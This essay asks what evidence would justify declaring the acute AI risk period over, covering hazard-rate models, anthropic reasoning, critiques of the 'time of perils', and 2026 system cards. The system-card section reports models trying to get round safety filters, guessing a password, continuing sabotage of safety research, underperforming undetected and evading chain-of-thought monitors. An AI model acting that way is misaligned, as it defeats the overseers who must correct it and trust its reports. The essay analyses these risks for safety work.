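# Declaring the acute AI risk period over: the evidence required and the danger of declaring too early

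## What the acute AI risk period is and what ending it means

The acute AI risk period is the time when advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so people have to make decisions about it quickly. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control to AI systems. People who use the term expect the period to end either when the catastrophe happens or when the danger falls and stays low.

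A government or laboratory that takes emergency measures during the acute risk period, such as halting the training of more capable models, will at some point have to decide whether to lift them, and on what evidence. An all-clear is a public declaration that the period is over, made by a body whose statements others act on. Nobody has yet given one that commands general agreement, and plans for AI safety can be vague about this last stage. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, asked for "a clear exit plan including an argument that this exit state is acceptable". The commenter read the essay as ending roughly with solving the technical problem and then handing things over to the government.

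### The 2017 sequence

The term goes back to a December 2017 fundraising post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit, described its view of the world's strategic situation. MIRI worked backwards from a good long-run outcome, asking at each step what would most likely lead there, until it reached things people could do immediately.

The chain begins when researchers choose approaches to AI that people can understand and align. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. A project with a lead over its rivals, tight security and trustworthy leadership then builds an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the general range of human abilities, and gives it only the capabilities its tasks require. People set this system to a small number of concrete scientific and engineering tasks,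 which yield what MIRI called a risk-mitigating technology. Using that technology ends the acute risk period. A stable period follows, in which people build up the knowledge and judgement they lack before they settle the long-term future.

MIRI wrote that several plausible technologies existed but named none of them. It offered the whole chain as the most plausible, but not the only, explanation if success came. So the post gives an order of events but no test for whether the third-from-last event has happened. It does imply that a discovery on paper would not be enough, since somebody has to build and use the technology.

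The argument for putting off irreversible choices until the acute period ends is that people would otherwise make them in ignorance and haste. People can say very little with confidence about what a desirable long-term future looks like. MIRI expected that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would make catastrophic mistakes, both in picturing the goal and in carrying it out. Suppose the group with the first powerful system builds its own idea of a good society into it because a rival is three months behind. If the idea is wrong, it may be impossible to remove. If the group waited until the danger had passed, it would have time to debate the idea and change its mind.

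The two stages may be hard to separate in practice. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared possible end states for AI governance, discusses an "AI leviathan," a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with the power to stop everybody else from developing dangerous AI. Such a body could end the acute period. But if its makers built it badly, humanity might have no way to change course, and creating it would have been an irreversible choice even though it was meant to postpone such choices. MIRI's conditions (minimal capabilities and a project committed to the common good) reduce this worry but don't remove it, because somebody still holds the power in the meantime.

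In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI moved policy and communications ahead of research, with an international agreement among major governments as one of its aims. Its research scientists have also written that smarter-than-human AI will result in what MIRI calls "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build it this decade. On that view, the 2017 route, in which the first such system ends the danger, is unlikely to work in the near term.

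The idea of an acute AI risk period resembles an older, broader claim that humanity is living through a once-in-history "time of perils" and will either secure stability or perish. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) associates this claim with Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord. The time of perils also includes the risks from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, which could continue after the acute AI risk period ended.

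### Hazard rate, state hazard and step hazard

"Substantial chance" is hard to work with unless it refers to a specific length of time. Risk over time is usually measured by the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to pace AI development, gives an example. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. If the same rate holds for ten years, the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

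Gan illustrates the acute period with an example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that example, the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 75 percent over 18 months of unrestrained progress, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or nearly 0.08 a month on average. The 75 percent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it gives an idea of what "acute" means to people who hold this view.

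The danger can build up in two ways, and the difference matters for declaring the period over. State hazard accumulates for as long as a capable system exists, while step hazard accumulates with each advance to a more capable one. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and illustrates state hazard with asteroids. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could.

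Suppose a deployed AI model has a state hazard of 0.002 a month. Two years of use then carry a risk of just under 5 percent, and a third year adds more. Suppose also that training its successor, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries a step hazard of 0.1. The risk from that step is a little under 10 percent whether it takes three months or three years, unless somebody uses the extra time to make the successor safer.

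Gan points out that if developers take the same steps more slowly, people live with state hazard for longer and face just as much step hazard in total. During a full pause nobody takes a new step, so only state hazard builds up. Gan expects safety research to lower both kinds of hazard. An uneventful pause is poor evidence for ending the pause, because step hazard would return once it ended.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead treats the creation of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a single step. Total existential risk would probably stop growing afterwards, either because the catastrophe had occurred or because the system could prevent all later ones. If that is right, surviving the step is most of the evidence needed to declare the period over. This account suits a world in which one system quickly brings about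 either outcome. If several developers each release a stronger model every few months, Gan's account seems the better guide, because it treats each release as a new step, with state hazard in between.

Leaving emergency measures in place is not automatically the cautious choice, because both accounts agree that delay carries risks. The 2022 paper points to the natural and man-made risks to which humanity stays exposed while it waits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally that halting development is not safe once any risky technology exists, because further development can also speed up technical solutions and make societies rich enough to pay for more safety.

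A body considering whether to lift restrictions also can't rely on waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent a month, about 89 years out of 100 would still pass without one. Someone who initially thought a monthly risk of 1 percent and a risk of zero were equally likely should, after one year without a catastrophe, put only about 53 percent on zero. Similarly, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Convergence Analysis still denies that the world is secure against nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only as long as nuclear powers behave roughly like rational agents.

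### Four kinds of evidence

Proposals for ending the period therefore rely on evidence about the causes of the danger. For example, developers might verify that powerful systems are aligned, and inspectors might establish that no one is developing dangerous AI recklessly. Defences might hold against any attack AI makes possible, and the institutions that maintain these safeguards might prove durable.

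Verified alignment would deal with the danger at its source, but alignment is hard to verify. A system that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only during tests, so good results support a claim of alignment only to the extent that the system could not tell it was being tested. In 2017, MIRI asked for more than tests. It wanted developers to be able to reasonably explain what all the AGI-grade computation in their system was doing, and to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that the system was aligned.

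Even a proof of that quality would cover only the system its developers had examined, and one firm's aligned systems do not restrain another firm. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, sets out three severe risks: takeover by misaligned systems, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group that controls it. Alignment addresses only the first. It may make the third worse, since such a group would need systems that reliably do what their owners want.

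Evidence that nobody is developing AI recklessly would close the gap between firms and between states. It has to cover everyone because, as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues, a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority puts the security of all states at risk, including careful ones. A worldwide moratorium is the most straightforward way to produce such evidence. Convergence Analysis holds that a moratorium would guarantee safety from AI for as long as it succeeded, but would need unprecedented coordination and tight control over computing power, despite strong incentives to cheat.

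Whether danger continues during a pause, as Gan remarks, depends on when the pause begins. A pause that starts before anyone has built a dangerous model prevents both hazards, but one that starts afterwards leaves the danger from models already running and from any stolen copies. In either case, the evidence covers only present conduct, and a state that is not building dangerous AI now could start the next month.

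Defences depend less on other people's restraint. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the term "defensive acceleration" for a strategy in which governments and technologists push protective uses of AI ahead of harmful ones, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. AI can strengthen defence directly, whereas a nuclear weapon can deter another but cannot stop one that is already on its way. But Convergence Analysis notes that people often cannot tell beforehand whether a technology will favour the attacker or the defender, and that profit-seeking companies have no particular reason to build protective technologies first. A defence that withstands every current model may also fail against the next one, and protection against hackers or engineered disease may be of little use against a misaligned system that the defenders themselves rely on.

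Lasting institutions matter because each of the other findings describes the world at one moment. Somebody has to keep inspecting and keep the power to act on what the inspectors find. Yet an institution can keep its name and budget and lose its competence. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay about handing decisions over to AI, argues that people learn to judge difficult work by doing comparable work, so their judgement decays once they give the hard decisions to AI. Their reviews can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to produce the work themselves, and if the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss. This is a forum argument with no measurements behind it, but it raises a problem for declaring the risk period over, because paying for human expertise looks most wasteful in the calm that follows. A lasting institution could also enforce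 bad rules.

An all-clear may not need all four in full, because progress on one can reduce the need for another. If every developer used a cheap and reliable alignment method, inspectors would have less to look for, and if nobody built dangerous systems, defences would matter less. Convergence Analysis treats the moratorium, the leviathan and defensive acceleration as separate possible routes to safety and does not choose among them, though it suspects that defensive acceleration would work better as a complement to another route. Substitution has limits, because strong alignment evidence from one laboratory cannot make up for a lack of evidence about a laboratory that nobody has inspected.

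### Two ways to be wrong

Since all of this evidence is incomplete, a body that rules on the matter can err in either direction.

| | The danger persists | The danger has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **A trusted body gives the all-clear** | False all-clear: people drop safeguards they still need | Correct all-clear |
| **No trusted body gives it** | Correct caution | Overdue all-clear: people keep restrictions they no longer need |

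We can observe which row the world is in, but not which column. As one example of a rule, the AI Futures Project has proposed that no frontier company may incur more than 1 percent existential risk a month, as judged by third-party assessors. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, so the assessors would have no way to measure it.

A stricter standard of proof makes a premature declaration that the acute risk period is over less likely but a late one more likely. Only better evidence reduces both risks. A premature declaration can lead to irreparable loss, while a late one deprives people of the benefits of AI for as long as the delay lasts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the harm from delay as serious, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A catastrophe would reveal that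 a declaration was premature, unless luck prevented it, but people might never learn that a declaration was late because no event would have to reveal it.

### What a correct all-clear would leave open

A correct declaration that the acute risk period was over would mean that the risk of catastrophe from AI had become low and would stay low long enough for people to plan without hurry, a condition that writers on the subject call existential security. A small risk from AI would remain, as would the risks from asteroids and nuclear weapons.

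The end of the acute risk period would not mean that the future was good. Convergence Analysis says its end states preserve humanity's options but do not describe human flourishing. Poverty, injustice and bad government could all outlast the period. It could end successfully under a bad regime that people could still remove, but not under a permanent worldwide tyranny, because a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects is itself an existential catastrophe. In MIRI's sequence, decisions about what kind of future to have come only after the stable period, so the people who declare the acute period over need not know the answers.

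## Existential security: a lasting safe state or a falling hazard rate

The philosopher Toby Ord made existential security a central goal in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He describes it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it is the first of three phases in his strategy for humanity. In the second, the Long Reflection, people work out what kind of future they want, and in the third they bring it about. The order resembles MIRI's sequence from 2017, except that Ord's first phase must address every existential risk, including those unrelated to AI.

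Aird's *What is existential security* quotes Ord's book on the two strands of his first phase. Humanity has to preserve its potential by getting out of immediate danger, and protect it with safeguards that will also work against dangers nobody has foreseen. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire and protecting to making sure fire never threatens again. A pause in AI training belongs to the first strand, so by Ord's standard its success alone could not justify declaring the acute risk period over.

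Ord wants humanity to set a risk budget for its entire future and use it sparingly. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers an impossible and perhaps counter-productive target. At a steady risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5 percent of the time it has survived so far. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century (1 percent, then 0.9, then 0.81), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46 percent. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because some work, such as building institutions that manage risk, lowers the danger in many centuries, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may eventually run out.

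Convergence Analysis applies the goal to AI through what it calls a theory of victory, which combines a secure end state with a plausible strategy for reaching it. It considers the objection that managing risk is a continual process in which the danger never becomes negligible. It replies that this is not good enough for existential risk, because any non-negligible risk makes catastrophe almost certain given enough time. Yet the standard it sets is a finite expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Whether that is long enough depends on how risk accumulates over time.

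### Four paths for the hazard rate

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. Over a short interval Δt, humanity's chance of coming through is about 1 − h(t)Δt. The chance of surviving a long period is the product of these terms. The logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x when x is small, so the logarithm of the product approaches minus the sum of all the h(t)Δt. In the limit, the chance of surviving until time T is

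S(T) = e^(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt.

The probability of surviving to time T depends only on the cumulative hazard, H(T), so ten years at a hazard rate of 1 percent per year are as dangerous as one year at 10 percent.

If the hazard rate stays at 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard reaches 1 after a century, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. If the rate instead starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the total hazard over all future time is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance of surviving forever is about 87 percent. If the rate drops once to 0.01 percent a year and never improves further, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 90 percent.

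A rate can also keep falling, but too slowly. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and follows 0.1/(10 + t), with t in years. It halves in the first ten years, as on the halving path, but doesn't halve again until year 30, or a third time until year 70. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows without limit, so the chance of survival tends to zero.

| Hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
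|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| One-time drop to 0.01% a year | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, falling in proportion to 1/(10 + t) | 79% | 63% | 50% | 0 |

For the danger to end permanently, the hazard rate has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite, and that sum has to be small. A rate that falls by a fixed share each decade meets the first condition, as does one that falls as 1/t², but one that falls as 1/t does not, even though it keeps declining. Aird notes that risk may occasionally rise as long as the trend is down.

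A constant rate can also be good enough if it is tiny and the future is finite. Aird imagines that humanity reaches an insurmountable limit, such as the death of the last stars, in a trillion years. At a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk until then would be about 1 percent. A rate of 0.01 percent a year might be low enough if people needed 1,000 years for their Long Reflection and could accept a 10 percent chance of not finishing it. An all-clear therefore has no definite meaning unless the body giving it states a period and the total risk it accepts over that period.

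Expected time to failure is a poor standard for existential security. If the hazard rate is constant, the expected time is one divided by the rate, so 1,000 years corresponds to a risk of 0.1 percent a year and a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century. An expected time of 300 years, which would count as "several hundred", leaves a 28 percent chance of catastrophe within the first century. Ord estimates the total existential risk by 2100 at one in six, so a world could meet this standard while being in more danger than Ord thinks we are in now.

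When the rate is falling, the average time to failure misleads in the other direction. On the path where the rate falls in proportion to 1/(10 + t), the average is infinite because a few extremely long survivals pull it up, even though catastrophe is certain eventually. The chance of surviving a stated number of years is a better measure.

The early years would also give little warning that the hazard rate was falling too slowly. After ten years, the rate is 0.5 percent a year on both the halving path and the slower path, and the chance of having survived is about 93 percent on either. Nobody can measure the hazard rate directly, and even someone who could would struggle to tell which path the world was on. They would need a reason to believe that whatever had lowered the rate so far would go on lowering it.

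### What quiet years prove

One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, but a longer quiet record puts an upper limit on the annual risk. If the chance of catastrophe is p a year, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent, since any higher rate would produce such a quiet run less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n a year.

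Twenty years without a catastrophe exclude, at this level of confidence, only rates above about 14 percent a year by the exact calculation, or 15 percent by the rule. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a catastrophe within a century would be more likely than not, but the chance of none in the first twenty years would be about 82 percent. Excluding a rate of 1 percent a year takes about 300 years without a catastrophe, and excluding 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

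The same reasoning works for any length of record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, applies a 5 percent cut-off to vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy any nearby planets. None has occurred in our neighbourhood in about 13.7 billion years, so the average interval between them should be at least 4.5 billion years, roughly a third of the record. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, so the 3/n rule excludes natural extinction rates above about 1.5 in 100,000 a year.

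Humanity had advanced AI for almost none of those 200,000 years, so surviving them isn't evidence that AI is safe. It does make it unlikely that existential risk has always been high. But if the risk has now risen, we can't tell from the record whether the rise is temporary or permanent, because the record ends just as the rise begins.

The number n should count only years in which dangerous systems existed. The rule also assumes a constant rate, but a year with one generation of models may reveal little about the next. A treaty that relaxed its limits after a fixed number of years without incidents would have both problems. The quiet years rule out only rates above the bound, so a body with good independent evidence about the causes of the danger could reasonably believe that the rate was far below it.

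### Whether survivors can learn from their survival

Some writers have doubted that quiet years prove even this much. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so anyone looking back will find a past without one, whether the danger was small or large. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. The title refers to the histories that nobody could be around to observe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had similarly argued in 2005 that the Earth's survival for billions of years does not by itself rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years.

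If this is right, the 3/n rule fails for extinction. Surviving 20,000 years would be as uninformative about the risk as surviving 20, because anyone able to count the years must have survived them.

Thomas rejects the claim. He argues that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it makes no difference in itself that we could not easily have had other evidence. He compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it, their long lives show nothing about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians anyway. If the researcher picks ten young people at random to follow it and all of them live to 100, that is good evidence for the diet. So what we can learn from a group of survivors depends on how they came to be studied.

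Thomas works this out with supervolcanoes. An eruption occurs before each human generation with probability P, and humanity survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, knows Q and wants to estimate P from the eruptions in the geological record. Ćirković and colleagues use P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. The chance of no eruption is then 0.5, and the chance of an eruption that people survive is 0.05. If a generation survives, the probability that it had an eruption is therefore 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true rate of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times higher, which matches the underestimate that Ćirković and colleagues report.

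Thomas accepts the calculation but says it leaves out how unlikely Jack's existence would be if eruptions were that common. Suppose Jack looks back on 22 generations and finds two eruptions, or 1 in 11. The chance that humanity lasted 22 generations is about 2 in a million if P is 0.5, and about 15 percent if P is 1/11. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. The number of eruptions favours the higher rate, because survivors should expect to see two in 22 generations if P is 0.5, and fewer if P is 1/11. But this shifts the odds by a factor of only about 15. Together, the evidence still favours 1/11 by about 5,000 to 1, so Jack can take the record at face value. Thomas calls ignoring the improbability of survival a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

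He adds a second observer to show that it doesn't matter that Jack's existence depends on the outcome. Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She would still exist if a fatal eruption had occurred, so she could have observed any history of the Earth, and she should conclude from the record that P is close to the observed frequency. Jack can know everything she knows about the Earth. He also knows that he is Jack, but that does not seem relevant to volcanoes.

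Thomas's argument depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on the event being studied. He holds that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to the known chances, regardless of what someone who had no idea which person they were would believe. But anyone who rejects his conclusion about Jack must say either that Jill is also wrong to trust the record or that two people with the same facts about the Earth should disagree about its volcanoes. Neither option seems attractive, so the 3/n rule probably survives, though it is still weak. After twenty quiet years, people are entitled to believe that the annual risk is below about 14 percent, but they need other evidence to believe that it is much lower.

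### Thorstad's challenge

Those other grounds would have to explain why the risk should fall a long way and then stay low. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that believers in a time of perils have not explained this. He is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but his argument also matters for anyone who expects to announce that the perils are over.

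Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, while at 0.1 percent it is worth almost a thousand. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. Higher risk makes the work seem more urgent, but it also leaves less of a future to save, because if risk stays high, people who survive this century will probably perish in one of the next few.

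A time of perils changes the result only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 percent a century during that period and calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
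| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He illustrates the first condition with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the risk lasts a weekend, the person should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they are practically certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Pessimists believe that risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Thorstad examines three arguments that it will fall instead.

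Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and Ord lists civilisational virtues, such as patience and unity, that might grow. Thorstad thinks the argument gives too little detail and the likely gains are too small. Unity, for example, would lead governments to care about all of humanity rather than just their own citizens. But many countries already hold at least 5 percent of the world's people, so unifying them would make existential risk at most twenty times more important to their governments. He thinks the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger.

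Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, a forerunner of his later work with Trammell, provides what Thorstad considers one of the best arguments that risk will fall. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts them towards safety until risk falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad replies that danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly worry about technology. Safety research can also create risks. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it, and Ord advises against developing one. Safety is also a global public good, so each country has reason to let others pay for it, even if an optimal allocation would end the danger.

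Settling other planets, the last of the three, would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, compared with 1 in 6 overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. He says the questions this raises are too difficult to address within a paper. This is the main argument for the acute AI risk period, however. Its defenders reason that a system capable of killing people on every planet would also be capable of protecting them if it were aligned. That would explain a fall in risk as large and sudden as Thorstad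 demands.

The symmetry may not hold in a world with several developers, since the ability to protect everyone does little good unless somebody also has the authority to use it. Nielsen (2025) also gives reason to doubt it in *ASI existential risk*, where he argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence confers and how much easier it makes creating dangerous technologies, so people who focus on rogue systems miss much of the problem. If he is right, the hazard rate could stay high when many people control aligned systems, and alignment research could even speed up the arrival of catastrophic capabilities.

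Another reply is that risk per century may be the wrong unit. Much of the danger from new technology may be step hazard. If only a limited number of steps lie ahead, their total hazard is finite, and the risk will fall when the steps run out, even if people grow no wiser. This is the most direct answer to Thorstad's question, and it fits Ord's suggestion that technology may reach a ceiling. It requires that the steps are limited in number and that the state hazard each one leaves behind is small or shrinking, and nobody has shown either for AI.

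Some critics reply that even a small chance of a time of perils is enough to restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. Thorstad concedes in a forum exchange that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would be enough. That may justify working on AI safety, but it doesn't help a government decide whether the danger has passed. The government needs the low-risk future to be likely, and if the chance of it were only one in a million, the government would have reason to keep every safeguard.

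*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises calculations that ignore background risk, the risks that an intervention leaves untouched. The same criticism applies to an AI all-clear, because hazard rates add together. If nuclear war, engineered disease and all other non-AI threats together carried an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, even if AI posed no risk.

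### A suspension without end

Some researchers doubt that the danger from AI will ever end on its own. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect society to enter what they call a state of vulnerability. In this state, an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect this because capabilities keep improving and companies and states gain by giving AI more freedom in high-stakes settings such as military operations and AI research.

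Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, but so could an unrelated malfunction. They therefore argue that even a complete solution to alignment would not end the danger, because it is difficult to ensure in advance that a system will never malfunction. Most of the paths they map for a vulnerable society eventually lead to a loss of control, and only a small minority stay safe for as long as the advanced system is in service.

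They conclude that society should hold the danger in "perennial suspension", with several layers of safeguards that it never removes. Governments would model specific threats, define acceptable uses of AI and keep emergency plans they could carry out quickly. Developers would test each system against the threats in the setting where it will operate, limit how it can affect its surroundings and have people and other AI systems monitor it. Under this scheme, no one would declare a general all-clear, because the safeguards are what prevent the catastrophe.

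The argument is weaker than it may seem, because "eventually" does not specify a rate. Any constant hazard, even Aird's 1 in 100 trillion a year, leads to catastrophe in the end, so showing that most paths end badly does not show whether they do so in ten years or in a billion. Stix and colleagues say they offer no quantitative estimate of the risk. They also use "loss of control" for a range of events. The most severe is human extinction, but the range also includes bounded loss of control, in which people can still contain great damage at a high cost. A society could suffer bounded loss of control several times without an existential catastrophe.

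Their case against relying on alignment alone is stronger. Even if researchers had solved alignment, systems that run power grids or weapons could still malfunction in ordinary ways, so solving alignment would not be enough to declare the period over.

Perennial suspension is compatible with existential security if a safe state can depend on constant maintenance, as Ord's lasting safeguards do. A country below sea level must keep repairing its dykes even after it stops treating floods as an emergency. Similarly, people might one day be able to make decisions about AI without hurry, while inspections and limits on what AI systems may do continued indefinitely. Anyone declaring the acute risk period over would then have to specify which measures must stay and which can end. The maintenance would also have to become more reliable over time. If it failed at a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year,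 and each failure meant catastrophe, humanity would again have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

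## The 2026 system cards: what would count as verified alignment

When AI developers release a major model, they publish evidence about its alignment, usually in a system card, which is a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. A system card describes one developer's model at one time, but an all-clear would also have to cover other developers' models and models nobody has trained yet. The system cards from summer and autumn 2026 are still worth reading closely because they contain some of the developers' most detailed reasons for believing their own systems will not cause a catastrophe.

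### Claude Opus 5: "very low" risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) rates alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which came out earlier that year. The company uses "alignment risk" to mean the risk that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable a significantly harmful outcome. It does not give a probability or a time period for "very low".

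Anthropic based the rating largely on a comparison with another model, Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, that its alignment properties were no more worrying, and that it was not good enough at covert action to reduce Anthropic's confidence. Anthropic therefore kept the earlier rating, so if that rating was too optimistic, the one for Opus 5 is too.

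Most of the new evidence comes from an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions. In each session, one AI model puts Opus 5 in a simulated situation, such as a coding job with a chance to misuse its access, and another AI model scores what it does. Opus 5 did better than its recent predecessors on most measures. But the scores depend on which situations Anthropic chose, and Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. They don't measure how often Opus 5 would misbehave in ordinary work.

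Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, the model tried to get around a safety filter or a network restriction. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to guess the password. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and that the behavior did not reflect significant risk. That seems a fair reading of Opus 5, but an all-clear would also have to cover later models, which could do far more damage while trying to finish a task.

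Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The main outside check on alignment came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research. The model never did so unprompted. When UK AISI gave it records of work in which sabotage was already under way, it actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 attempts. The true rate in this kind of test could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. UK AISI warned that it had tested only a limited range of situations and no route to catastrophe other than research sabotage.

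### GPT-6 Astra: better behaviour, less revealing reasoning

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

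But Astra is harder to monitor. Models like it write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to search this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. The method works only if the model's actual reasons appear in the text. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

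This makes the improvement in behaviour harder to interpret. If monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45 percent of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Lower sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the monitors see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. Still, anyone relying on the lower count would have to show that the monitors had not simply become less sensitive. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

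The problem may get worse with later models. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

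In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had listed this behaviour as an improvement in its predecessor, Astra. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse than Astra, or OpenAI may have tested it more strictly. Either way, Astra's good result was not enough to clear the next model. OpenAI deserves credit for letting a bad test result stop a release, and a body that gave an all-clear would need to be just as willing to reverse itself.

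### Claude Opus 5.5: a better score and a worse rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit and is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's rating of "very low" two months earlier.

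The change to "low" came from a company-wide risk report that Anthropic published in August, not from Opus 5.5. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already rated the risk low rather than very low, citing the company's greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents. So Anthropic had become less sure of its overall risk assessment even as its audit scores improved.

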